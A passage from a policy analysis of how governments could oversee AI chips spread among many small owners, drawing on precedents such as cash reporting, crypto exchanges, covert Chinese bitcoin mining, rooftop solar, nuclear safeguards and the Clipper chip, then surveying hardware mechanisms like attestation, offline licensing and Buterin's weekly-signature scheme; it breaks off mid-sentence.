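Legislators have been slow to adjust the threshold for cash reports, even though inflation erodes it more slowly than falling prices would erode a compute threshold. Banks and other businesses filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a letter from two chairmen at the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want a higher threshold. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the threshold, but the agency had left the change out of its current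 proposal. Five years would be a long time between adjustments to a compute threshold, since at Rahman's rate the cost of reaching it would fall by almost four-fifths in that time.

Banks may stop reporting on certain low-risk business customers, but large banks told GAO that they rarely do so because documenting an exemption costs more than filing the reports. An exemption for small chip owners would also achieve little if they had to prove every year that they qualified.

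Compute is easier to oversee than cash in one respect, because a training run loses efficiency when it is split among ten small clusters, while ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000. But banks are licensed businesses with examiners and compliance departments, and most companies that resell or rent out a few hundred chips are not.

### Cryptocurrency exchanges and private wallets

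People can keep cryptocurrency in a private wallet, which is software or a device that stores their keys, and pay each other directly without a bank. Most people use an exchange to buy coins or convert them to ordinary money, so regulators focused on exchanges. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its rules to them in 2019. Under its Travel Rule, an exchange that sends coins for a customer must identify the sender and recipient and pass that information to the business receiving the coins.

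Seven years later, many governments have passed the law but not enforced it. In a survey by FATF (2026), 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the relevant question reported that they had passed Travel Rule legislation, but 55 of those 91 reported taking no supervisory or enforcement action on it. In FATF's formal assessments, only 59 of 149 jurisdictions had satisfactory licensing requirements for exchanges and similar businesses.

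Exchanges can also move to countries with weak rules, and some operating there advise customers elsewhere to hide their location. Others open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary individuals, then pass their own customers' trades through those accounts. Someone could similarly rent chips from a careful neocloud and secretly sublet them to people the neocloud would have refused.

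Nobody has to report a payment between private wallets. A public blockchain shows the payment but not the names of the people involved. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tried to measure how much money moves this way, but gave up on a definitive figure because different companies' data disagreed too much. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect and assess such data. The equivalent for AI is an owner who trains a model on its own chips. Officials would know even less about that, because there is no public record of what chips compute.

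In October 2026 the US regulator FinCEN dropped both a 2020 proposal to extend its rules to private wallets and a rule on mixers, according to Pape's (2026) *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*. Mixers are services that pool coins to hide where they came from. MLex's *Proposed virtual currency reporting rules withdrawn by US FinCEN* reports that the agency cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. The decision therefore doesn't show whether the rules would have worked.

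When people trade through software instead of an exchange, it can be unclear who is responsible, as it would be for a training run with no organizer. FATF's standards cover such software if somebody actually controls it, even if that person is hard to identify, but not if nobody does. The distinction is sensible, but few governments have managed to use it. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any trading software in their territory that the standards would cover, and two had licensed or registered any. Identifying who is responsible for training runs has been easier so far, because the organizers publish the results under their own names.

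Some issuers of stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them in anyone's wallet. One issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group that American officials accused of laundering money. The group then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. A buyer who objects to controls in Nvidia's chips can't respond by making its own, because designing and manufacturing an advanced chip is far harder than issuing a coin.

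### Bitcoin mining in China and the United States

Bitcoin miners resemble owners of AI hardware more closely than Bitcoin wallet holders do. They run many specialized machines that use a lot of electricity and can work almost anywhere. China banned mining in June 2021. It was still one of the main mining countries then, although its share had already been falling.

Researchers at Cambridge estimate each country's share of bitcoin mining from the locations that mining pools record. These pools combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. By this measure, China's share fell to zero in July 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. It then recovered quickly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a sudden rise in covert mining, and the school's data put China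 at 21.11 percent of the world total, second only to the United States.

The fall was partly real, since the network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from the public blockchain, roughly halved in the weeks around the ban. But the data also suggest that Chinese miners used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they thought it was safe to stop. The figure of zero showed only that no miner was reporting a Chinese location to the pools.

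Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* quotes the Cambridge researchers' explanation that miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. It also puts the Chinese total in September 2021 at 30.47 exahashes, or 30.47 million trillion calculations, per second. The most efficient machines then on sale used about 30 watts for each trillion calculations per second, so:

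30.47 million × 30 watts ≈ 900 megawatts

Older machines would have needed more power. Even the lower figure is enough to run about 700,000 H100s, not counting cooling, so scattered sites under a national ban can together hold a very large amount of hardware. Some local officials may have known about particular sites. The mining was covert only in that it was illegal and its operators tried to hide it.

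Cryptocurrency mining is the most worrying precedent for detecting small AI clusters by their electricity use. Wasil and colleagues also expect that rough measurements of energy use may detect only large violations. However, mining is much easier to scatter than AI training, because a mining machine needs very little internet traffic and starts earning money as soon as someone connects it to a pool. Running finished models or generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning would be closer to mining.

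In the United States, where cryptocurrency mining is legal, the government had trouble getting figures even from companies that operated openly. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which collects energy statistics, estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, according to Utility Dive. To get a better figure, the agency obtained emergency approval to survey miners about their energy use.

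The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group sued on February 22. They argued that the rushed approval broke the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies can demand information, and that some of the data was proprietary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) reports that the government settled on March 1, on terms very favorable to the miners. Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle* reports that the agency dropped the survey and promised to destroy the answers it had received. The agency would have to give notice and take public comments before trying again.

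The agency lost because it had used an emergency procedure and the industry was organized enough to challenge it within weeks. Scattered ownership had little to do with the loss, since Riot is a publicly traded company with large, conspicuous sites. Chip owners could challenge a hurried registry on the same grounds, so a government that waited for an emergency before asking who owned the chips might have to give back the data it collected.

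### Rooftop solar panels

Electricity grid operators lost the ability to monitor small owners of solar panels, then partly regained it. An operator has to match supply and demand from second to second. When a household uses power from its own panels, the operator sees only that the household is drawing less from the grid. A few thousand such households make little difference, but on a sunny day a few million can supply more power than any single power station.

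Germany discovered that a safety rule for small solar systems had put the grid at risk. For some years, the rule required their inverters, the devices that convert the panels' output into the alternating current used on the grid, to switch off if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2. This was harmless when there were few such systems, but by 2011 the country had more than 20 gigawatts of solar capacity, much of it with this setting. If the frequency had reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny afternoon, the grid could have lost far more power at once than the 3 gigawatts that European operators held in reserve for sudden losses.

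A 2012 German regulation required grid companies to have roughly 300,000 existing solar systems adjusted. The companies could do this because owners had to go through their local grid company to connect their panels and collect a subsidy. In 2019 Germany also opened a national register of generators. Owners must register a new system within a month or risk losing their subsidy payments.

Australia, with more than 4 million rooftop solar systems, relies more on installers. Since 2020 they have had to give details of each new system to the local network company, which passes them to the national market operator. That year South Australia also required every new system to have an agent who could switch it off remotely. The market operator first used this power in March 2021, when sunshine was strong and demand was low.

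Inverter standards were harder to enforce than registration. Australia introduced a stricter standard in December 2021, but the market operator later found that, in a large group of new inverters, installers had set fewer than half correctly. Compliance improved considerably after manufacturers changed the installers' menus and default settings. Getting a few manufacturers to change their products was evidently easier than retraining thousands of installers.

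Solar registration works because owners register to get a grid connection and, for many in Germany, payment for their power. Someone who buys sixty-four AI chips usually needs neither a subsidy nor a special connection. Chips can also be resold within hours, while solar panels stay on the roof for decades.

Grid operators need less accuracy than some proponents of chip tracking want. An operator who knows about 98 percent of the solar panels can estimate the rest from the weather and past demand. An equally incomplete register of chips could show how widely they were spread, or which regions had the most, but it could not rule out a secret cluster.

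### Small quantities of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors can't easily tolerate an error of a few percent, because a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and allow inspections. Many of these states have almost none, and since the early 1970s the agency has offered them a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspections.

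A state was eligible for the protocol if it had no nuclear material in a reactor or other facility and held no more than about one kilogram of plutonium, or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The plutonium limit was about an eighth of what the agency considers enough for one weapon. The natural uranium limit was about as much as the agency thinks could yield a weapon after long and conspicuous enrichment or irradiation.

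The original protocol had a basic flaw, because it left the agency with little means of checking whether a state that claimed to qualify was really below the limits. The exemption freed the state from submitting an initial list of its material, and the agency gave up its right to carry out routine inspections there.

In 2005 the agency's governing board decided that this was a weakness and changed the standard text. States with the new protocol must submit an initial report, allow inspections, and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. States that have or plan a facility can no longer use the protocol. Routine duties remain light, so a country with a few radioactive sources in hospitals and no reactor doesn't need a large nuclear bureaucracy.

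The board could not impose the new text on states that had signed the original. Saudi Arabia signed the original text in June 2005, three months before the change, and kept it until the end of 2024 while building a small research reactor. Some states still have the original text.

An equivalent rule for chips would exempt small owners from regular reports but require them to make one declaration when they buy and allow an occasional inspection. The first sales record could serve as the declaration. The delay in replacing the old protocols also suggests that an exemption is hard to withdraw, particularly if the government promised it in writing.

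When a nuclear inspection gives an unclear result, inspectors often recount the material at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which uses an IAEA framework as the starting point for its own, notes that recounts are slow and costly. A recount at one large data center would be inconvenient, but officials might never finish one if the missing chips could be at any of 10,000 small sites.

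Nuclear limits have a major advantage over chip limits because ten tonnes of uranium can produce no more weapons now than in 1975, while the model that sixteen H100s can train gets better every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency also deals mainly with governments, which have far more to lose from a false declaration than an anonymous buyer of used servers does.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a different approach to privately owned hardware. It wanted companies to use a new encryption chip, called Clipper, in telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip to protect calls from everyone except investigators with legal authority to listen. It worked as follows:

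1. Each chip received its own permanent key at the factory. Two government agencies each kept half of a copy.
2. When two people started a secure call, their chips encrypted it with a temporary key.
3. Each chip also sent a short access field, which contained its serial number and the temporary key. The chip had encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one.
4. Investigators who had permission to tap the call read the serial number, asked the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key, and used it to recover the temporary key.

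The number of people who owned the phones didn't matter, because the government would hold a key to every chip from the start. Owners wouldn't have to report anything.

The technical weakness was in the access field. A receiving chip decrypted a call only if the field looked valid, but it checked this with a number only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, and then send strongly encrypted calls or messages that investigators could not decrypt. The check had only 65,536 possible values, and the search took about 42 minutes on average on the device Blaze tested. That was too long for most phone calls but not for stored files or messages. Two people could also defeat the system by encrypting their conversation by other means before it reached the chip.

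Blaze had a test device and the same access to it as any owner. The NSA had kept the encryption method secret, so few outsiders could look for mistakes before the government adopted the chip as a standard.

Clipper had almost no support outside the government. Civil liberties groups objected to agencies keeping keys to private conversations. American companies expected foreign customers to reject phones whose calls the US government could decrypt. The standard was voluntary, and people who wanted privacy could already get free encryption software such as PGP. Few private buyers wanted the phones, and the administration had effectively abandoned the plan by 1996.

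Clipper is evidence that a voluntary control fails when buyers have a good alternative, though it is sometimes taken as proof that governments cannot build controls into hardware that people own. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption did, so a manufacturer could probably make most of them accept some form of monitoring. But the foreign customers' objection to Clipper is nearly the same as Nvidia's worry about chips that report their location. Blaze's result is also a reason to let outside researchers attack any such mechanism before millions of chips depend on it. Much depends on what the mechanism does, since proposals for AI chips range from signing a short message to shutting the chip down.

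### Where the cases agree and disagree

In each of these cases, officials got most of their information through a business that owners had to use, through the makers of the equipment, or, in the nuclear case, through governments, rather than by approaching owners one at a time.

| Case | Whom officials relied on | Main gap | Closest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Banks and other cash businesses | Amounts split among banks | Customers who split rentals among cloud providers |
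| Cryptocurrency | Exchanges | Payments between private wallets | Owners who train on their own chips |
| Chinese mining | Police and electricity suppliers | Small sites with off-grid power | Hidden clusters that need little communication |
| Rooftop solar | Grid companies, installers and inverter makers | Older or wrongly configured systems | Small owners with no reason to hide |
| Nuclear material | Governments | States that nobody could check | An unverified exemption for small holders |
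| Clipper | The chip's maker | Other encryption and a forged access field | Controls that owners tamper with or avoid |

The cases differ in how much they exempt. American cash rules produce far more reports than investigators read, while the original nuclear protocol left inspectors with too little information to know whether the exemption was justified. The revised protocol is probably the better model for small chip owners because it keeps the initial declaration and the right to inspect but drops most of the routine paperwork.

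These cases also differ on whether manufacturers can solve the problem. Inverter makers improved compliance with a few changes to their products, but the Clipper chip failed. Callers care far more about who can listen to them than homeowners do about the frequency at which an inverter switches off. Similarly, owners of AI chips would probably accept a chip that confirmed its serial number once a month more readily than one that reported their workloads.

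Oversight seems to depend more on whether owners are willing to be found than on how many there are. Grid operators keep track of millions of solar systems, while Chinese authorities failed to stop far fewer cryptocurrency miners, who had strong reasons to hide. If a government treated small chip owners as suspects, or gave itself the power to confiscate their hardware, it could push owners who would otherwise have cooperated into hiding. That would be a serious drawback of a strict limit such as the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, even if most owners obeyed it.

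Fixes made after the hardware had spread were expensive or incomplete. German grid companies had to adjust hundreds of thousands of inverters, and the nuclear agency spent two decades persuading states to give up a protocol it had offered them. Most AI chips still belong to a few companies, so a government could set up a registry and agree on its limits with those owners before the chips reach the resale market.

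## Hardware that proves how it is used, and who controls it

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip or its firmware that report on, prove or limit how the chip is used. If a chip produces reliable evidence about its own use, an inspector can learn as much from one in a university as from one in a Google data center. Where these mechanisms work, oversight depends less on how many owners there are and how carefully they fill in forms, and more on the chip's manufacturer and whoever holds the mechanism's cryptographic keys.

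Timed location checks are the mechanism closest to wide use. Other mechanisms deal with what a chip is, whether it may run, which chips it can work with and what it has computed.

### Signed reports of identity and state

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of its identity and the software that controls it. A check goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signature but can't forge it.
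2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records the version. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The person checking the chip sends it a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with its record. Because the number is new, the reply can't be a copy of an old one.

The checker learns that a genuine chip with a particular identity and firmware has replied. The reply contains none of the owner's data and doesn't show who the owner is.

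Nvidia's H100 can already do this, according to Ansari. Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, which lets customers use a cloud company's machines without exposing their data to the company. The same technology can keep a developer's secrets from an inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

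A chip could also sign certificates of the code and data that went into a model, and an open-source project already does a limited version of this. But a developer could train a second model and leave it out of the certificates. To prevent that, the chip would have to log everything it ran, with no way for the owner to turn the logging off. Nobody has found a reliable way to recognize models and data that an owner has disguised. *Resourced Authority* (2026) also points out that attestation can show how much compute a model used, but not whether the result was harmful.

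Large training runs are a further problem because they use many GPUs together. Ansari, relying partly on work from 2024, reports that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU jobs, though Nvidia had suggested it would add support in its next generation.

The checking is also weak in practice. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a supporter of the technology, argues that the infrastructure for attestation does not work at scale. For example, a checker needs a current list of acceptable firmware, and a university that hadn't updated its servers for a year could fail the check despite doing nothing wrong.

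### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing gives a chip permission to do a limited amount of computing. The chip enforces the limit without an internet connection:

1. An authority signs a license for one chip, with a budget of operations or an expiry date.
2. The owner loads the license, and the chip checks the signature.
3. The chip counts down as it works.
4. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads another.

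The license proves that somebody approved a certain amount of computing. The authority learns who requested it and how much, which a startup planning a new model might prefer to keep private.

In a 2024 RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues proposed that chips without a valid license should drop to 1 percent of their normal performance. They compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already in a customer's processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give the licensing authority much more discretion. The authority could approve or refuse each license renewal according to current risks and the owner's compliance with safety rules, and so pause AI development after the chips had been sold.

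*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. It relies on three fairly common security features, and public documents suggest that the H100 has all of them. Without hardware changes, however, this version is open to physical tampering.

Ansari describes a sturdier design, with 10,000 small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry and need its own valid license. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up very little of an H100:

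10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for tamper protection. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

### Limits on which chips may communicate

Kulp and colleagues also proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips. An auditor could then confirm which chips belonged to a cluster, and a regulator could limit how many joined it. Neither would learn from this what the cluster was computing.

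H100s already have fast links within a group, but no product enforces this kind of limit. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative.

Fixed sets would also do little against the training methods that scattered owners use. One proposal would cap communication outside the set at just under one gigabyte (eight gigabits) per second, but in simulations by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo could train a 671-billion-parameter model over links less than a quarter as fast. Fixed sets would be more useful against someone who bought hundreds of small groups of chips and tried to combine them into one conventional cluster.

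It would also hurt some honest small owners. A laboratory that bought used chips from two failed startups might find that the chips couldn't work together at full speed until somebody authorized them as a new set.

### Records for checking a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed keeping records that an inspector could use after the event. Chinchilla was a language model from 2022, and the question is how to catch a secret training run of that size or larger. The procedure combines records on the chip with records kept by the developer:

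1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the part of the model then in its memory. Because the moments are random, the owner can't swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
2. The owner stores the copy. The chip saves only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that is almost impossible to match with different numbers.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
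4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that would have led to that copy of the model. The two sides test it by repeating parts of the training on machines they both trust.

Inspectors can use a genuine transcript to work out the total training compute, or whether the data included a forbidden category. They do not need to see the data or the model, because the trusted machines can report just the agreed facts.

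This is still a design, and a dishonest developer may be able to invent a transcript that passes a simple test. Researchers are still working on better tests. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to identify which jobs it should record, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Shavit also wanted an exemption for teaching and small experiments, where compliance would cost too much.

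### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would enforce rules on the chip itself and report almost nothing. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass this check without permanently disabling the device, and that officials be able to change the rules without new hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report for the British government research funder ARIA, developed the idea. In its designs, a "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. If a rule barred training runs from passing 10²⁵ FLOP without approval, the guarantee processor would keep count and stop the run at the limit, or sign a statement that the run had stayed below it. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would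 erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) stress in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the processor could support claims about a chip's future behavior as well as its past behavior. This is an advantage over inspecting records, because a rival government may care more about next month's training run than last month's.

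No complete version of this hardware exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changes to firmware, devices added to existing hardware and new circuits inside the chip. Ansari reports that the designers were confident some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought high physical security could take several years. They also came to think that fully automatic checking was unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. No one yet knows how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

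| Mechanism | What others can learn | State in 2026 | Main weakness with many small owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | A chip's identity and firmware | In products, built for cloud privacy | Don't show who owns the chip |
| Time-limited licenses | Who asked to compute, and how much | Design, perhaps possible on H100s | Don't show which chips are working together |
| Communication limits | Which chips form a cluster | Design | Scattered training needs little bandwidth |
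| Stored training records | Agreed facts about a run | Design with unfinished tests | One owner may not have the whole transcript |
| Flexible guarantees | Whether a chip kept to agreed rules | Early design | The sealed device is in the owner's hands |

### Chips in homes and small offices

A large data center has locked doors, cameras and employees who might report tampering, while someone with a server in a spare room can tamper with it alone for months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for running sensitive models, relies on restricted physical access, fixed software and limited outside connections, conditions that few small offices could match.

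The security features in today's chips are designed for a different threat: they protect one cloud customer from another. Ansari notes that they do not protect the GPU's own operation from a physical attack. Related products have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware trust technologies. Some companies have improved, though. Known ways around the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

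Ansari argues that protection against companies and private groups only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government laboratory might defeat the security of one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Scattered ownership could even help, since tampering that needs skilled work on each machine is hard to organize among 500 people. It would not help if they could all use the same firmware flaw.

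CNAS (2024) recommended starting with chips that visibly show when they have been tampered with, for use where occasional inspections are possible, and making later generations harder to tamper with so that inspections matter less. Someone has to inspect the first chips in person, which brings back the cost of visiting thousands of small sites. Resale is also a problem, because a broken seal doesn't show which of a chip's successive owners broke it.

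Replacing flawed hardware would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of four million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. A manufacturer could negotiate a replacement program with five large owners. If there were thousands of small owners, it would first have to find them, and some would keep using the old chips.

Even if the new features have no flaws, older chips without them will be in use for years. If every AI chip sold from January 2027 had all the new features, 50 to 65 million H100-equivalents would still lack them. Shavit concedes that unmonitored chips limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect. Firmware updates would let inspectors detect smaller runs, but only where owners installed them.

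Separate monitoring devices could cover some older hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, proposes devices that record traffic on a data center's network. Inspectors would receive only signed hashes of the recordings. Later they could ask the operator to put a random sample of the recordings into a secure system, which would disclose only what both sides had agreed on.

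This suits a building with thousands of servers better than an office with one. When a job fits on a single eight-chip server, the chips exchange most of their data inside the server, where a device on the office network can't record it. The draft also assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. It also appears under the title *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and in a discussion there its author agrees that tracking chips is essential but treats it as a separate problem.

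Most of these proposals also deliberately exclude gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them would affect few people. But a network like Pluralis's, which ran mainly on consumer and workstation cards, could grow without using any chips with the new features.

### Finding one run among many owners

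A rule about total training compute applies to a whole run, but each chip can count only its own work. A 30-day license for an H100 running at half its peak speed would cover about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use up about 7,700 such licenses. If 500 owners requested about 15 each, the authority would see the same requests whether the owners were training one model together or 500 separate models.

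The chips could label each signed count by training run, and an organizer or regulator could add up the counts with the same label. This would work well unless a dishonest organizer gave different labels to different parts of the run.

Shavit's method is better suited to a divided run, because the developer has to explain a sampled chip's copy of the model using the whole model's training transcript, which includes work done on other people's chips. But in a pooled run, the owner of the sampled chip may not have that transcript, so the organizer would have to keep it and supply it on request. If the organizer lost it or disappeared, an honest owner could fail the inspection.

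The more chips a training run could be hidden among, the more chips inspectors have to check. Shavit calculates how many randomly chosen chips they would have to check for a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If one company has 100,000 H100s, about 770 checks a year are enough. If the run could be anywhere among ten million H100s, inspectors need about 77,000 checks a year. That number is the same whether the chips have ten owners or ten thousand, provided that inspectors know about all the owners.

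Shavit estimated that a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 checks a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of checks grows with total computing power in use, so today's larger stock would require roughly 400 to 500 inspectors.

This assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is realistic mainly when many of the chips are in one place. If small owners held 5 percent of the hardware and each of their sampled chips needed a separate visit, inspectors would have to make about 20,000 to 25,000 visits a year. If each inspector could make 100 visits a year, that would take another 200 to 250 people. A modest spread of ownership would raise the cost considerably but not make inspection impossible.

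Owners could instead send their chips to an inspection center, as Shavit suggests. A cloud company would hardly notice a missing server, while a startup might lose its only one for a week.

Small training runs are much harder to find. Catching a run slightly larger than the one that produced Covenant-72B among ten million H100s would take about 1.3 million checks a year. Random inspection looks impractical for a government worried about runs of that size.

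### Who holds the keys

Manufacturers have most of this power now, because they usually decide which firmware a chip will accept. They know the hardware and can fix it quickly, but they also have commercial reasons to restrict its use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms, for instance by stopping customers from training AI on gaming cards instead of more expensive chips. That would shut out many of the small owners that decentralization is supposed to help.

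A government could take over part of this role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an outside verifier could take over approving firmware if the manufacturer's keys were revoked. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a milder arrangement, in which the US Commerce Department would certify chips with strong security features. Without a license, companies in less trusted countries could import a small number of ordinary chips or a larger number of certified ones. Foreign startups might get hardware they otherwise couldn't buy, but they would depend on the US government's assessment of the chip, and perhaps on its willingness to renew their licenses.

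Joint control would make it harder for one country to abuse the keys. Ansari describes proposals in which large training runs, or the licenses for chips, would need approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari rates this as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled how to choose the members and what to do when one fails to respond. Joint control might not make a small owner any safer if every government in the group disliked what the owner was doing.

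Another option is to fix the rules when the chip is made, so that nobody can change them. This protects owners from a future government, but the rules would soon be out of date, because developers keep needing less compute to reach a given capability. The flexible designs allow updates, so someone has to be trusted to write them.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a form of joint control in the essay *d/acc* (2025). He wants technology that spreads power and favors defense, so his proposal has attracted interest from people who would normally oppose a central off switch. He would first make people liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and turn to hardware only if stronger measures were necessary.

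Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a trusted component that let the chip keep running only if it received three signatures every week. Three major international bodies would supply the signatures, and at least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The aim would be to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

Because the same signatures would work on every chip, the three bodies couldn't switch off a university they disliked, or quietly exempt an army, without treating everyone else the same way. The chip also wouldn't need to report its owner, location or work, so the scheme would be far less intrusive for small owners than individual licenses.

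It would also provide no monitoring. The three bodies would have to learn from other sources that someone was training a dangerous model, and could then stop that run only by shutting down nearly everyone's AI systems. They would probably be very reluctant to shut down hospitals' systems along with a reckless developer's, so the threat would be hard to make credible.

Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto. Suppose that each one accidentally missed one week in a thousand. The chance that chips everywhere would stop at least once in a year would be:

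1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14 percent

If any two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but a single body could no longer force a halt. The bodies could reduce accidents by issuing signatures several weeks early, but a pause would then take longer to take effect.

Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and he expects that weekly signatures would be too much of a nuisance for anyone to extend the scheme to consumer devices. But this exemption might not separate small owners from large ones. A university's server can contain the same B200 chips as a giant cluster, so a rule built into the chip would cover both.

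A pause would also leave a lot of computing power available. One percent of the estimated stock at the end of 2026 is 500,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as xAI's two Colossus clusters had at the end of 2025. If that hardware were old and scattered, it would be far less useful than Colossus. If it belonged to a state that made its own chips without the trusted component, the pause might give that state a large advantage. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

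### Backdoors, shutdown and foreign buyers

Critics often call all these mechanisms backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get into a machine, but the term fits some much better than others. A chip that signs a report of its firmware doesn't have to accept any commands. A licensed chip doesn't need hidden access either, but its owner depends on someone continuing to sign its licenses. A flexible system that accepts new rules is the most exposed, since anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to change what millions of chips do.

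Publishing the design, which the government did not do with the Clipper chip, would let outsiders look for mistakes. Ansari notes that the guarantee processor could use existing open-source security designs. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for an open, publicly backed research program to develop the technology. A foreign buyer would still need assurance that its chip matched the published design, and checking this is an unsolved technical problem.

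Remote shutdown is harder to defend to foreign buyers. A hospital in Brazil might trust the chip's engineering and still fear that a trade dispute would stop its computers. Ansari contrasts remote shutdown with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and can't turn off their reactors. Governments that import chips have good reason to resist giving the exporting country the power to shut down their data centers.

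Some buyers would accept monitoring if it got them more chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable information about where exported chips are and how people use them could reduce the need for broader export controls. A Malaysian startup that now needs an American license for 64 chips might gladly install a reporting tool to avoid the wait. It would have less reason to accept a shutdown switch, especially if a competing supplier offered chips without one.

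*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to let inspectors see every license without being able to refuse any. The country or company under inspection would use a few of its own chips to issue licenses to the rest. Inspectors would know which chips these were and monitor everything sent to and from them. Because inspectors could not withhold licenses, the owner's machines would keep running if relations broke down. Spare issuing chips in secure storage would protect against sabotage. Inspectors would have only a few machines to watch in a large data center, but small owners would need to share an issuer, or inspectors would have to put a monitor in every office.

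## Designs that aim to keep both dispersed ownership and oversight

Small owners could keep their own chips but share a license issuer, so that inspectors would have only one machine to watch. Other designs make similar compromises by housing many people's chips in one building, imposing duties only when owners combine their hardware, checking chips at the factory, or dividing the records among several overseers.

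### The case that both goals are possible

A government that wants warning of dangerous models mainly needs to know about large runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore limits its proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave smaller projects alone. It would require declarations from organizations with large clusters or large, decentralized quantities of compute. Someone with ten chips would matter to officials only after joining a much larger project, and such projects usually have an organizer and many participants who know about them.

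Having many participants can itself help oversight. The same report notes that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a secret project has and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret run has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it. If one company hides the run and 30 employees know, the chance that somebody reports it is:

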